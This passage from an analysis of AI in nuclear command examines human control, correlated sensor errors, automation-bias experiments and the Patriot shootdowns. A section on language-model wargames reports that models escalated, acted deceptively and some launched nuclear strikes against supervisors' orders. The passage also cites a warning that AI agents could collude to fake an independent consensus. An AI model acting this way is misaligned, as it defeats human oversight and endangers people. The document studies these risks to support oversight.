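Leader B waits whether the analysis gives 1% or 95%, while leader A waits only at 1%. Changing the analysis therefore changes what A does but not what B does, and replacing A with B changes the decision only at 95%. Because control depends on the situation as well as the leader, an analyst has to apply the test to many cases.

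Leader A does nothing wrong by responding to the analysis, because any sensible decision depends on evidence. A leader who ignored all evidence would pass the first half of the test. In a more revealing version of the test, the analyst corrupts the analysis while keeping the sensor data and the leader the same, then checks whether anyone notices before the outcome changes. If nobody does, an error that nobody chose has determined the result, even though the leader is still applying the same standards.

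| | A different leader would choose differently | A different leader would choose the same |
|---|---|---|
| A false analysis changes the outcome | The leader and the analysis share control | The analysis has control |
| A false analysis makes no difference | The leader has control | Procedures or circumstances have control |

The last cell covers General Butler's complaint that the launch procedures pushed any president towards the same decision. A leader can lose control in that way without any AI.

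Military staff could run the test in exercises. They could give pairs of similar officials the same sensor data, with a true analysis for one and a false analysis for the other. They could then give the same analysis to pairs of officials with different views. If the choices differed in 12 of 20 pairs when the analysis changed, but in only 3 of 20 when the official changed, the analysis would seem to have had more influence than the person. The figures would be rough, because nobody in an exercise believes that millions of people are about to die. In a 2025 article, Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, since no simulation captures the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

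The result also depends on which outcome the analyst examines. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a false attack. No nuclear launch followed, so human control held for that decision, but it failed for the fighters and the president's command aircraft, which took off in response.

### The argument for a shift

The argument that automated analysis takes control away from a president has five premises:

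1. The president cannot see the raw sensor data.
2. The president has only minutes to decide.
3. The president receives one fused picture, which combines many sources into a single account of the event.
4. The president chooses from a prepared menu of responses.
5. A person in this position does not effectively control the outcome if the picture is wrong.

If software produces the picture, then some control has passed to the software, or to the people who built it.

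Three of the premises are true even without AI. No president has ever watched the radar returns, and few could interpret them. Deadlines are short because missiles arrive quickly, and AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave less than ten minutes for a decision because sensors would detect them later. Planners were already shortening the menu of options on paper in President Carter's time.

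*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, argues that they effectively function as decision-makers because they structure people's choices, even where humans formally keep the final say. That claim is too strong for nuclear command. A short menu of options limits a president who accepts it, but a president can also refuse every option or ask for a new one. Whoever writes the menu has effective control only to the extent that time or habit stops the president from doing either.

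The third premise is only partly true today. NORAD's commander gives a single assessment, and correlation software already merges messages. But a conference connects several command posts, some with their own sensor data, and the officers can disagree aloud. When people assemble a picture this way, they can often see where its parts conflict. In June 1980, conflicting numbers helped expose the false alarm.

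A model that produces the whole account could remove those signs. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the human mind, compares a search engine, whose users weigh several sources, with a chatbot that returns one fluent synthesis. It calls the change a transfer of "epistemic agency", roughly the work of deciding what to believe. The comparison only partly fits a president. Unlike an ordinary user, a president with six minutes to decide can't usefully open another website, but does have trained staff to check the answer.

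That staff is the reason to doubt the fifth premise as it stands. Presidents have always tested warnings through other people, who check with the sensor sites and can tell the president how sure they are. If information that a leader can test through others didn't count as testable, no head of a large organization would control anything. So the argument succeeds only if the staff can't test the picture either, and the important question is how AI affects their ability to do so.

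### What AI takes from the staff

An officer who doubts a learned model's conclusion can't look for the faulty step because, as Lin explains, the model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that nobody can translate into understandable rules. A model can produce an explanation for its answer, but Paul Scharre pointed out in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (2025) that this explanation may not be the real reason.

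Scharre's opponent in the debate was Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who had worked at the Pentagon. She supported using AI in almost all of nuclear command except the automatic release of weapons, and argued that the person who decides should always be accountable. The moderator asked whether people could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the decision and something went wrong. "No," Mineiro replied. "You would not." This is a serious concession, because a president who wants to test a warning by questioning the person behind it may be unable to identify that person.

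The president may not know to ask whether AI contributed to an assessment. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text and images, in assessments that support nuclear options. He warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to work out how AI shaped the intelligence. Disclosure would help, but being told only that AI contributed to an assessment is not much use to someone who has six minutes to decide how far to believe it.

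Shanahan said in a speech in Washington in September 2026 that the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with direct authority over nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). He said the most advanced models increase automation bias and also bring a risk of "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious and potentially more dangerous.

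One way to distinguish automation bias from epistemic capture is to ask what would happen if the person checked. An officer with automation bias has other evidence available but doesn't examine it properly. Training can help with that, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less of this bias at the US Military Academy than among the public. But an officer whose whole view of the situation comes from AI might check a warning against an intelligence summary, a map of enemy forces and a forecast of enemy intentions, and find that they all agree. If they agree because related models produced them, more checking would only make the officer more confident. If "epistemic capture" refers to this condition, it is worse than automation bias because it also misleads careful people.

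No public evidence shows that any nuclear command is in this condition. Reaching it would require AI in intelligence and planning as well as in warning, and much of that work is done outside the nuclear system. But some of the effect could appear much earlier, once two supposedly separate reports depend on the same model.

### Two sensors and one model

A second sensor is valuable because it is independent of the first, and a simple example shows how much value is lost without that independence. The example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The chance of a real attack on a given occasion is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without an attack.

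If 100 of 10 million such occasions are real attacks, and one channel detects 99 of them but also produces about 10,000 false alarms, then only about 1% of the attacks it reports are real.

Now add a second channel whose errors are independent of the first. Both channels detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. Of the 10,000 false alarms in the first channel, the second repeats only 0.1%, which is 10. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is

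$$\frac{98}{98 + 10} \approx 91\%$$

Suppose instead that one AI model interprets the data from both channels and makes the same mistake in each. All 10,000 false alarms now appear in both channels. The true chance of an attack is still about 1%, because the second report adds no information. But a briefer who assumes the channels are independent will tell the president it is 91%.

Leader A, who launches at 90%, would launch. A has not been careless and has even insisted on two kinds of sensor, the safeguard that US procedures recommend.

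Complete dependence is an extreme case. The table gives the chance that an attack is real when both channels report one, for different amounts of overlap in their false alarms.

| Share of the first channel's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 1% |

The second row is the most worrying. If the second channel repeats one false alarm in a hundred, a warning that should be 91% likely to be real is only about 50% likely to be. A tester would need a great many recorded false alarms to distinguish a repeat rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, so a command could lose most of the benefit of its second sensor without finding out.

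Shared errors can also hide an attack. If two channels each miss one real attack in 100 and their errors are independent, both would miss one attack in 10,000. If they share a model and miss the same attacks, both would miss one in 100.

Channels can share a model in less obvious ways than a single program reading two sensors. Two contractors might train separate models on the same simulated attacks. An intelligence report might draw on the satellite alert that it seems to confirm. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that AI agents could collude to create a false consensus by producing material that looks like several independent sources. A warning centre could get the same result without collusion if one model wrote two of the reports given to the commander. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat,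 2026) calls the general problem "algorithmic monoculture" and argues that it removes the variety of thinking that lets people recognize what shared models cannot.

Warning displays were never perfectly independent, and in 1979 one test program corrupted several at once. Lin thinks an AI integrating all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic test supplies all the data that an attack would. He is right about an AI that received everything through the affected computers. A separate data route from the sensors protected the officers from this mistake, and a command can keep or remove that route when it installs AI.

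People can also supply an independent check from what they know about the world. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning of five American missiles. In the CSIS debate, Scharre said that Petrov wondered why the United States would start a war with only five, and knew that the satellite warning system was new and might not work. He reported a malfunction. Neither thought came from the satellites, so a satellite fault couldn't corrupt it. Petrov's reasoning could still have been wrong, since a country might begin with a small strike, but he and the machine were likely to make mistakes on different occasions.

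### Better machines and weaker checks

A supporter of AI could accept all this and reply that a sufficiently accurate model needs less checking. Whether that is true depends on how many errors get past the staff:

$$\text{errors that reach the leader} = N \times (1 - c)$$

Here *N* is the number of false analyses the machine produces over some period, and *c* is the share that people catch. Suppose an old system produces ten false analyses and the staff catch 90% of them, so one reaches the leader. A new system produces only two, a fifth as many, but the staff now catch only 50%, so one still reaches the leader.

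If a machine makes a fifth as many errors but the staff miss five times as large a share of them, as many errors get through as before. The better the staff were at catching errors, the smaller the decline that cancels out the improvement. Staff who used to catch 90% of errors would have to fall to 50%, while staff who used to catch 99% would only have to fall to 95%.

Complacency is the obvious reason checking might weaken. *Position* cites research in which people checked confident automated advice less when they were short of time, as a warning crew would be during an apparent attack.

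The share of errors that people catch can fall even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose the old system produced ten false analyses, nine obvious and one subtle, and the staff caught only the obvious ones. The new system eliminates eight of the obvious errors. The staff still catch the remaining obvious error and miss the subtle one, so their success rate falls from 90% to 50%. The rate falls because the new system removed errors that the staff were already catching, so telling them to be more vigilant would achieve little.

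A commander could tell these explanations apart by planting the same mix of false analyses before and after the change and counting how many the staff caught. The test would have to be kept well away from the live warning system, because in 1979 test data entered NORAD's live system and produced a false warning of a Soviet missile attack.

The better machine has advantages that this calculation leaves out. With eight fewer false analyses, crews lose less sleep, commanders put fewer aircraft into the air, and people spend fewer minutes catching errors. The danger is that these benefits are easy to see, so officials will trust the machine more because it makes a fifth as many mistakes, although the same number of false analyses reach the leader.

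### Would a president defer to a machine?

Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, thinks that fears about AI and nuclear decisions rest on a misunderstanding of politicians. In AI Frontiers he argues that leaders would neither surrender the decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement. They are very self-confident, and would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone start a nuclear war. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

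Singer adds that voters would punish any leader who proposed such a thing, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Militaries also have little need for it. They want AI to find and strike thousands of moving targets in conventional wars, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

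This is a strong case against the idea that a president would knowingly let a machine choose, but control could shift without the president deferring to a machine. A president who distrusts AI and rejects all its recommendations can still believe that 200 missiles are on their way because a general said so on the telephone, and the general may have got the number from a model. The president's own judgement, which Singer expects to prevail, would then start from the model's output. The comparison with the Supreme Court has the same weakness, because a president considering a nominee has weeks to decide, can read the candidate's opinions, and will hear from people who object.

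Singer accepts much of this later in the article. He warns that AI can add to misperception in a crisis, and that leaders who are short of time tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. His disagreement with Shanahan is fairly small, because both expect a human to make the decision and worry that AI could mislead that human.

The argument would fail for a president who distrusted machines enough to adopt Leader B's policy of never launching before a warhead lands. Such a president would keep control of that choice however bad the analysis was, and could not start a war over a false warning. Ordinary scepticism offers much less protection, because it only raises the standard of proof. A president who demands 90% certainty instead of 50% will still act on a false warning that the analysis rates 91% certain.

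### More choice in the same few minutes

Some advocates of AI think it could give a president more control. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, argues that critics should compare AI decision support with what a president has now, not with an ideal. Ford, a former senior US arms-control official, believes the present menu of strikes is quite limited, although planners have worked for years to widen it. If a president wanted to spare some targets and add others, the staff could do little in a few minutes. AI might produce the new option and estimate its military effects and the harm to civilians. Ford admits that a president might decide better with many advisers and several days, but replies that neither will ever be available in a missile attack.

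The second half of the test supports him. One president might accept at most 10,000 civilian deaths, and another might accept 500,000. If the smallest prepared strike would kill a million, both would reject it, and the difference between them would have no effect. If software can design a strike that would kill 100,000, the second president might order it while the first would still refuse, so the outcome depends more on who is president. In this example, greater control also makes a launch more likely, so more control does not necessarily mean more safety.

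Ford's proposal does less to meet the other half of the test. The president can't check the estimate of 100,000 deaths, and a mistake in it could change the decision. A strike the software had just designed would also have had less legal and military review than the prepared ones. Above all, the software would give the president more and better ways to respond to an attack without making it any clearer whether there was one, and using any of them after a false warning would start a war.

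Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that AI will narrow the choice, because an algorithm might give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that omits creative solutions a person could have suggested. Either Ford or Kimball could be right about the same software. A president who could tell it to spare the capital and get a new plan back would have more choice, while one who received three ranked strikes and no reminder that waiting was possible would have less.

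Ford acknowledges that overwhelmed operators may rely on a machine so heavily that they essentially cede their judgement to it. A human who is supposed to make each decision then merely oversees decisions the machine has made. Ford still thinks well-designed support might be a definite improvement on the present arrangements.

At the CSIS debate, Mineiro argued for using AI to gain time, since the president can use any minutes that software saves in characterizing an attack. Scharre agreed that gaining time was a good aim but doubted that AI would achieve it, because leaders who didn't know whether to trust an algorithm's prediction might just have one more uncertainty to deal with.

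Extra minutes increase control when the president can use them to get independent information. Mineiro is right if faster analysis lets the staff sort out the satellite data first and leaves the president free to wait for the radars. But if a confident early assessment encourages the president to decide before the radars have detected anything, the faster analysis has reduced the president's control.

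### Whether anything has shifted

The hardest objection to answer is that presidents never had the control they are supposed to be losing to automated analysis, because they already relied on other people's judgments. Engineers chose the sensors' thresholds, NORAD's commander rated confidence in the warning, planners wrote the options and a general decided how to present them. Software has been part of this process for decades. Mineiro said that AI is already in almost every part of nuclear command, including the analysis of missile-warning data. Shanahan concedes that some of AI's incremental effects might not differ substantively from those of the pre-AI era.

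This is largely right about the president's position, since the president had little direct control over the analysis in the first place. It also corrects the usual argument that control passes from the president to a machine. Warning officers have the most to lose, because they could compare sources, notice that the numbers made no sense and tell their superiors. If a model takes over that work, their influence passes to the people who chose its training data, set its thresholds and decided its initial estimate of how likely an attack was. Those people will usually be absent when the warning arrives, and they may never learn that they influenced it.

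Replacing several officers with copies of one model changes how the decision is made, even if the president's part in it looks the same. Officers who have different training and look at different screens make different mistakes, which gives them a chance to correct each other. That chance is lost with copies of one model because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Human staffs have faults that software lacks. An officer may skew a rating to please a superior or to avoid a response they dislike. Staffs can also share a false belief, as Soviet officials did when they fed VRYAN the evidence they expected to see. So automating a step is not always a loss. Control shifts when software judges an enemy's intentions, which nobody on the call can measure, but it hardly shifts when software calculates an impact point.

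### What human control requires

Lin considers promises to keep a human "in the loop" useful but inadequate, because they leave unclear what the human is supposed to do and even whether the loop includes assessing early-warning information. He finds "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" more reassuring. Neither phrase has a firm definition, but both at least direct attention to the human's role. He also thinks the role calls for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong people to decide on it.

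Lin also sees ways for AI to strengthen human control. It could flag signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, so that a person can review the case. It could also recognize authorized staff by the way they walk. These uses would help keep unreliable or unauthorized people away from the weapons, but they would not help a president judge a warning.

Lin's example of the fully automated chain implies that the leader must, at a minimum, have some information that did not come through the AI. This could be quite modest. For example, a radar operator who reads the track directly and reports it by voice would give the leader a second channel whose errors are mostly separate from the AI's, as long as the operator's display doesn't depend on the same model.

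The leader also needs to be able to act on a disagreement. Suppose the model assigns a very high probability to an attack and the radar operator can't find one. If the procedures call for waiting when this happens, the operator's report gives the president real control. But if silo-based missiles will be destroyed unless they are launched within three minutes, the president has no time to resolve the doubt. This is why Lin insists that nobody can assess AI in nuclear command apart from a country's forces and strategy. He notes that a country without silo-based missiles would not have to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether to give them up. Its president could wait to see whether the warheads arrive, which is the most reliable check on any analysis.

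## What experiments show about automated analysis and advice

Human-factors researchers have run laboratory experiments for decades to test whether people notice when a machine's analysis is wrong. The best-known summary is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In each, people did the same job with at least two different amounts of automation. The jobs included air traffic control, flying through icy conditions, supervising drones and running a simulated life-support system. In 14 of the experiments, the participants were students.

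The researchers counted a system as more automated if a machine did more of the work within a stage, or if it took over a later stage as well. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used only the ranking of the conditions by score. They summarized these rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no tendency.

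| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the machine worked but worsened it once the machine stopped working. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The results for workload and awareness are weaker. The workload result was borderline, and awareness improved rather than declined with more automation in two of the 11 experiments.

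The most relevant finding comes from six experiments in which the extra automation went beyond analysing information to selecting or carrying out an action. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers concluded that automation does most harm when it moves from analysis to choosing or acting, perhaps because people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and acting where a breakdown would be serious.

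This seems to support the arrangement American commanders say they want, in which machines sense and analyse and a president decides, but less strongly than one might expect from a correlation of −0.90.

### Where the line falls

Only two of the six experiments, both from the same laboratory in Berlin, measured how well people worked by hand after the automation broke down. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for dealing with equipment faults. The simplest gave a diagnosis, the next also recommended actions, and the most automated also carried them out. Participants worked by hand at the beginning and end.

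People who had used either of the first two aids controlled the equipment better by hand at the end than at the beginning, presumably through practice. Only the group whose aid had carried out the actions failed to improve. In the meta-analysis, this counts as a tie between two aids and a worse result for the third. Three aids make three pairs, and two of the pairs show a difference, so

$$\tau = \frac{-2}{\sqrt{3 \times 2}} \approx -0.82$$

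which is the figure the meta-analysis gives for this experiment. The drop therefore came between recommending an action and carrying it out. The other Berlin experiment cannot show a drop at the line between analysis and selection either, because it compared an aid that only diagnosed with one that also acted, and left out the step between them.

A simple explanation for both results is that people got less practice at a manual task while a machine did it for them. Skill at diagnosing faults did not measurably decline, even among people who had been receiving diagnoses from an aid. This is mildly reassuring about automated analysis, but they had used the aid for only two hours, and a warning officer might rely on one for years.

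A warning system that breaks down is less worrying than one that gives false warnings, because its operators can see that it has stopped. In 1979 and 1980, US warning computers kept running and displayed attacks that weren't happening.

### A wrong diagnosis

Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that people using an opaque early-warning system might defer to it in a crisis instead of using their own judgement. Manzey and colleagues measured a similar tendency under conditions that were much easier because participants could check all of the machine's output.

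Fifty-six engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm sounded, and they had to find the cause and order a repair while keeping the cabin air safe. They spent the first day learning to do this by hand. On the second day, one group of 14 continued without help, and each of the other three groups got one of the aids.

The experimenters told the groups with aids that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Participants had to click on a gauge to see it for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every gauge each participant checked. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

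| What the aid did | Stage it reached | Participants who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis | Analysis | 6 of 14 |
| Also recommended actions | Selection | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out after approval | Implementation | 5 of 14 |

This result is more relevant to nuclear warning than the one about breakdowns, and it does not support automating the early stages. A wrong analysis misled people about as often when the machine left every later step to them as when it did not.

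The groups were too small to establish that the three aids were equally misleading. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The experiment would have needed about 180 people in each group to distinguish 5 in 14 from 7 in 14. The much larger gap between the unaided group and the others is harder to attribute to chance.

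Other experiments did find that a recommendation made things worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that identified the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do about it. Correct information from either display helped. Pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, particularly when the display gave commands. According to Manzey and colleagues, pilots mostly went wrong by following the aid when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

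Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on military command-and-control decisions. Bad advice again reduced accuracy, most of all when the aid recommended one specific decision.

The results may differ because the tasks were different. In the space capsule, the diagnosis almost determines the right repair, so a recommendation adds little. The description of an attack doesn't determine the nuclear response in the same way, since a president who believes the warning can still wait. A recommendation could put extra pressure on the president, as it seems to have done with the pilots. Keeping software out of the president's choice looks sensible on this evidence, but it wouldn't remove the danger of a wrong analysis.

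Automating the later stages can also change how carefully people check the analysis. All three aids in the Berlin experiment gave the same diagnoses, but people whose aid would also act on the diagnosis took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 28 in the other two groups. They also skipped more of the necessary checks on the most complicated faults. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used essentially the same task, participants checked more when the aid acted by itself unless they vetoed it. That aid always waited for a fixed time before acting, so nobody could finish sooner by approving quickly. The wait may have encouraged people to check, but a country that plans to launch on warning has little time for such a wait.

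None of this means that the Berlin aids were bad. While the diagnoses were correct, people with an aid got almost every fault right, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. When the diagnosis was wrong, 24 of the 42 people with aids, or 57%, rejected it. If an aid is right a share *r* of the time and people keep behaving in this way, they do better with it than without it when

$$r + 0.57(1 - r) > 0.91$$

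or when *r* is above about 79%. An aid that was wrong once in every six faults would still have been worth having. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable in a simulator where a second repair order can correct the first. It is no guide to a decision in which one kind of mistake starts a nuclear war.

### Looking without seeing

People can show automation bias even when they check the automation's advice. In the Berlin experiment, 11 of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every gauge they needed to prove it wrong, and the other 7 had not. Those 11 had spent no longer on each gauge than usual, whereas people who caught the mistake had slowed down when the readings didn't fit.

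Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the gauges had shown. Eleven participants had accepted the diagnosis, five of them after checking everything necessary. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three reported a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the gauge had shown a much lower flow.

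Only one person had noticed the contradiction and followed the machine anyway. The numbers are tiny, but they are some evidence that a rule requiring officers to consult the raw data would not be enough. An officer could follow that rule, look at an empty radar display, and still believe the attack was real.

The second experiment also shows that seeing an aid fail early helps people avoid accepting its later mistakes. Of the 44 participants who saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered as it went on giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check it thoroughly.

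By this standard, the duty officers of the late 1970s and early 1980s were well prepared, because they had dealt with hundreds of possible threats that came to nothing. Software that removed most false alarms would also remove most of this experience, and officers might behave more like the group that had never seen a failure. Simulated failures could replace some of the lost experience if officers took them seriously.

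In the other Berlin experiment, 32 students saw an automated system make a wrong diagnosis, either during the day or between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Seven of the 16 tested by day accepted it, but only one of the 16 tested at night did. The tired students checked more gauges and took longer over it, apparently because they knew they were likely to make mistakes. This slowed their responses on a secondary task. The students had time to compensate for their tiredness, so the result doesn't show that a president woken at 3 a.m. would be unusually careful. But it does count against the assumption that exhausted people simply follow a machine's advice.

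### Advice about an aircraft

Some experiments come closer to military work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes one in which a computer located and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation, which the researchers take as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. The promises about nuclear weapons call for the same division of work. Quick responses are not enough, though, since an alert pilot can still fire at something the computer has misidentified.

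*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study of automation bias in a security setting. Its participants were about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or completely obscured aircraft.

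In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see AI's limits. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. People at the bottom of the index switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as background increased and then fell to 16% at the top of the index.

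The pattern supports the theory, but it is weak evidence of overreliance, because switching to a right answer counts the same as switching to a wrong one. Participants had also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. The curve is uncertain at the high-knowledge end, because the knowledge questions were so hard that only 25 people answered both completely correctly. Switching peaked near the sample's average knowledge score, so the people who switched most were fairly ordinary members of the public.

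The overall switching rate of 23% also makes people look more independent than they were. If half of the recommendations were right, half of them disagreed with the participant's first answer, however good that answer was. Assuming that people switched only when the advice disagreed with them, the rate at which they gave way was

$$\frac{0.23}{0.5} = 46\%$$

Participants switched their answers almost half of the time to follow advice that was no better than a coin toss. They could not have known this, because nobody told them afterwards whether the advice had been right. They did know how the researchers had described the adviser, but describing an AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points compared with describing it as still in testing. If officers behave similarly, a reliability label on a warning display will have little effect on how much they trust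 it.

Among the well-tested advisers, people followed the human analyst more often than the AI. An AI assessment would normally reach a president through an officer, so it might gain some of a human expert's credibility.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the public on the grounds that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft. This makes the study more relevant to a warning crew than to a president, but crews train for months and get to know their equipment. *What is Human in Judgment?* found lower automation bias at the US Military Academy, which suggests that studies of the public may overstate the bias among officers.

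### Crises played by language models

In another group of experiments, researchers tell language models to act as the leaders of countries and watch how a crisis develops without human decision-makers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarize two of these experiments in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models chose actions for simulated countries, ranging from sending messages and negotiating trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model simulated the consequences. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but all five models showed a statistically significant initial escalation, and some escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Most of the five occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons.

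Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results with 12 newer models, including some trained to reason at length before answering. The models sometimes took catastrophic actions or acted deceptively without being told to. Better reasoning didn't prevent this, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

These experiments test decision selection, and they are a good reason not to let such a model choose a response or rank the options. Even occasional escalation is a serious problem in a system that is supposed never to launch by mistake. The escalation rates are a poor guide to current software, because developers have since replaced all the models in the first study and most of those in the second. The rates would also be more informative if officials had played the same scenarios, since human leaders escalate too.

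The simulations provide little evidence about how people decide when they receive an automated analysis. How readily a model escalates when it plays a president may not predict how accurately it describes a missile track. Researchers would have to test a model's analysis by giving it ambiguous sensor reports and scoring its descriptions of the events. To learn about human control, they would also have to give those descriptions to human officers and observe how the officers used them.

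### From the laboratory to a warning centre

Laboratory failures have to be common, because nobody can wait for rare ones. In the first Berlin experiment, a fault came up about every seven minutes. If the aid had been wrong once in 10,000 faults, a participant would have met one wrong diagnosis in about

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{40\ \text{minutes}}{6} \approx 1{,}100\ \text{hours}$$

People are worse at noticing failures they don't expect, so the laboratory probably understates how often someone would miss a very rare one.

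Other differences work in the opposite direction. Every alarm in Berlin meant a real fault that had to be identified, whereas nearly all alarms at warning centres have been false, so officers in peacetime start by disbelieving them. The stakes should also make people more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as decisions grew more serious, but no experiment can test whether this holds when the stakes are nuclear war.

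The experiments also test people one at a time, while a threat assessment conference is a call among several people with different displays. Colleagues may catch what one person misses, or they may defer to whoever sounds most certain. The students could also inspect the equipment directly, which some officers can do but a president cannot.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to apply a figure such as 43% from a space capsule to a nuclear warning centre. But experiments can still reveal mistakes that a designer might otherwise think impossible, such as a trained operator looking at the reading that disproved a diagnosis and remembering the opposite.

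### A better experiment

A better experiment would test whole conferences of serving warning officers and the senior people who would join them. Some conferences would receive only sensor data, others would also receive a machine's description of the attack, and the rest would receive the data, the description and a recommended response. Comparing the three groups would separate the effect of automated analysis from that of automated advice. The Berlin groups were too small for this. Half of the conferences in each group would also have one sensor feed that the machine had not processed, to show how much an independent source helps.

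The organizers would give each conference only one false analysis, hidden among months of ordinary exercises. In some cases the machine would report an attack that wasn't happening, and in others it would dismiss a real one. Before discussing a response, the officers would each write down what the sensors had shown. The organizers could then distinguish officers who hadn't looked at the sensor data from those who had looked but missed the conflict with the analysis. They should also record whether the conference called in more senior people.

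The experiment could detect the effect of a false analysis with about 20 conferences in each group, if the analysis misled officers as much as it misled the students. It could need about 180 in each group to detect whether a recommendation adds a little more harm, which is probably more than any nuclear command could arrange.

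## What failures in conventional operations show

Conventional military operations provide evidence we can't get in a laboratory, because the crews are trained, the weapons are real and mistakes kill people. In the cases below, machines sensed or analysed while people still made the decisions, at least formally. The public mostly hears about automated analysis when something goes wrong, so these cases can show how errors get past people but not how often this happens.

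### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that uses a radar and interceptor missiles against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

One was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew checked for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send, got none and fired. They had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them.

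The board found faults at several stages. The missing reply, probably caused by a loss of power to the Tornado's identification equipment, was a failure of acquisition. The classification was a failure of analysis. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and these criteria were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew then made an error at the selection stage. Their training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

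This was roughly level 5 on the ten-level scale, since the machine fired only after people approved. But they had very little to check the classification against. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had incomplete information about the air traffic around them.

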